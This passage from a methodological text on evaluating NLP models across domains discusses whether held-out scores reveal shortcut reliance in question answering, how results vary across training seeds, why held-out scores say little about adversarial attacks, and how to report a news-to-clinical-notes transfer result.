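The subsets are therefore best treated as leads to investigate. A tester could look through half of the target documents for a group that can be clearly described, such as comments that quote an insult to condemn it, and then compare the models on that group in the other half. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their published abstract that the positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging, which fits the evidence better than the "often" in their preprint.

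### Whether a good score rules out shortcuts

A model can do well in a new domain by using a shortcut that also works there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested how well held-out scores identify models that avoid shortcuts. They compared ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained the other five.

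They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other question-answering datasets, and separately by how little each model depended on five known shortcuts. Two of these shortcuts are picking a phrase close to words from the question and answering a "who" question with the first person named in the passage. The other three involve any words shared with the question, rare words shared with it, and the length of the answer.

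To measure dependence on a shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. They calculated the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that is right on 90% of the first group and 81% of the second has a relative fall of 10%.

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The last column below converts τ to the approximate share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings.

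| Ranking by accuracy on | τ with shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD itself (in-domain) | 0.70 | 85% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

Two of the five held-out datasets, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, were much worse than the in-domain test at identifying models that avoid shortcuts. Models that depended more on the length of the answer even tended to score higher on NaturalQuestions (τ = −0.47). Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the datasets' format may be responsible. SearchQA passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions passages contain references, so the scores may mainly reflect how well a model handles the format.

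With only ten models, small differences between these figures mean little. Even if two rankings were unrelated, chance would make τ vary by about 0.25, so TriviaQA is not clearly better than SQuAD. The paper also gives TriviaQA's figure as 0.87 in a second table. Some of the agreement probably reflects overall model quality, since BERT-base, one of the weakest models, was last in most of the rankings.

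A dataset can rank models roughly by how little they depend on shortcuts and still put the wrong model first. NewsQA and NaturalQuestions both rank the same T5 model first, but Štefánik and colleagues report in an appendix that its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% when shortcuts failed, compared with 3.6% for the model least dependent on them. The difference is only about one percentage point, so choosing the T5 model would have done little harm here.

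The researchers tested whether the datasets share shortcuts by training RoBERTa-large on each one and measuring its dependence on the same shortcuts in SQuAD. The average fall was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, 15.3% after TriviaQA, 16.2% after SearchQA, and between 2.8% and 3.2% after the other three datasets. Models can evidently learn the same shortcuts from different datasets, so a shortcut can raise both in-domain and held-out scores. TriviaQA gave the best ranking when used as a test, but training on it produced one of the most shortcut-dependent models, so how well a dataset works as a test doesn't reliably indicate how well it works as training data.

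The questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons, which would exaggerate these drops. Still, Mikula and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Think Twice* by testing methods meant to remove shortcuts. These methods improved scores on other question-answering datasets, but less dependence on the known shortcuts could not explain the gains.

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut should therefore score the model separately on target documents where the shortcut gives the right answer and on those where it gives the wrong one. This works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Štefánik and colleagues took seven candidate shortcuts from earlier research, and only five clearly affected most of the models.

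### Training runs that tie in-domain

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce models with nearly equal in-domain scores and very different scores on other domains. The runs differ in their random starting weights and in the random order of their training examples. If two cues are equally useful in the source domain, these differences can determine which one the model comes to depend on, and the in-domain test won't show which.

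The effect can be large, as it was with the tissue images. Teney and colleagues used ten networks that had similar in-domain accuracy and differed only in the random seed of their first training. They retrained the final layer of each many times. Across these retrainings, one network's accuracy on the new hospital ranged from 45% to 70%, and another's from 65% to 90%. They also cite an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which versions of BERT trained with different seeds scored similarly in-domain on inference between sentences but varied widely on HANS, the test built around shared words.

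A claim about a training method therefore needs several runs. If target scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the method's average is about ±10 points after three runs and ±5 after five. Reporting only the run with the best target score would again leak test information by using the test domain to choose a model.

A claim about one finished model doesn't need this interval, because the user will deploy those exact weights. But the held-out score applies only to those weights. If the developer later retrains the model with a few more articles, the old score doesn't measure the new model's held-out performance, even if its in-domain score hasn't changed. The same applies when a provider updates a prompted model.

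### Ordinary documents and deliberate attacks

A held-out domain score averages over documents that people wrote for their own purposes, but someone trying to defeat the model will look for the cases where it fails. If a filter misses 2% of the malicious prompts in a new collection, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from each attempt.

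Fomin's held-out datasets test how a filter handles unfamiliar kinds of malicious prompt, but nobody wrote those prompts to get past that particular filter. Similarly, a detector of machine-written text may work on essays from a new university and still fail once students reword their drafts until it accepts them. To support a claim about attacks, the tester has to let people or programs attack the finished system, and report how many attempts the attackers had and what they knew about the system.

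Accuracy under adversarial attack is an equally poor guide to performance in ordinary use. Teney and colleagues treat adversarial inputs as an extreme change of domain, and note that others have found a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. A model that fails on sentences written to mislead it may still be the better choice for tagging a hospital's notes, because their writers aren't trying to mislead it.

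### Reporting a transfer result

A useful report gives readers enough detail to judge whether their own documents are similar to those tested and how much the scores could vary. The statement below does this for the transfer from news to clinical notes, using the published scores. The published totals don't allow resampling by document, so the intervals are approximate and assume a correlation of 0.05 between results within a document.

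Naik and colleagues trained an event tagger on news articles from TimeBank, using BERT with its weights fixed and no medical text or labels. They tested it on 45 sample clinical notes from a public website, 15 from each of three specialties, which are not a random sample of hospital records. The tagger found 55.9% of the events in the notes (95% interval 52% to 59%), compared with 86.0% (83% to 89%) in 54 news articles. Of the words it marked, 85.7% were events in the notes (83% to 88%) and 80.6% in the news (78% to 83%). Events make up 16.5% of the words in the notes and 10.9% in the news. Marking every verb in the notes would find 41.4% of the events, with a precision of 49.4%. The intervals cover the choice of documents but not variation between training runs. The medical guidelines count long-term states and habits as events, while the news guidelines mostly leave them out, and this accounts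 for an unknown part of the lower recall. Nobody has trained a tagger on these notes, so we don't know how far this one falls short of one that was. The result supports concluding that this tagger misses many events in notes like these, but it does not establish how the tagger would perform in other specialties or on a particular hospital's records.
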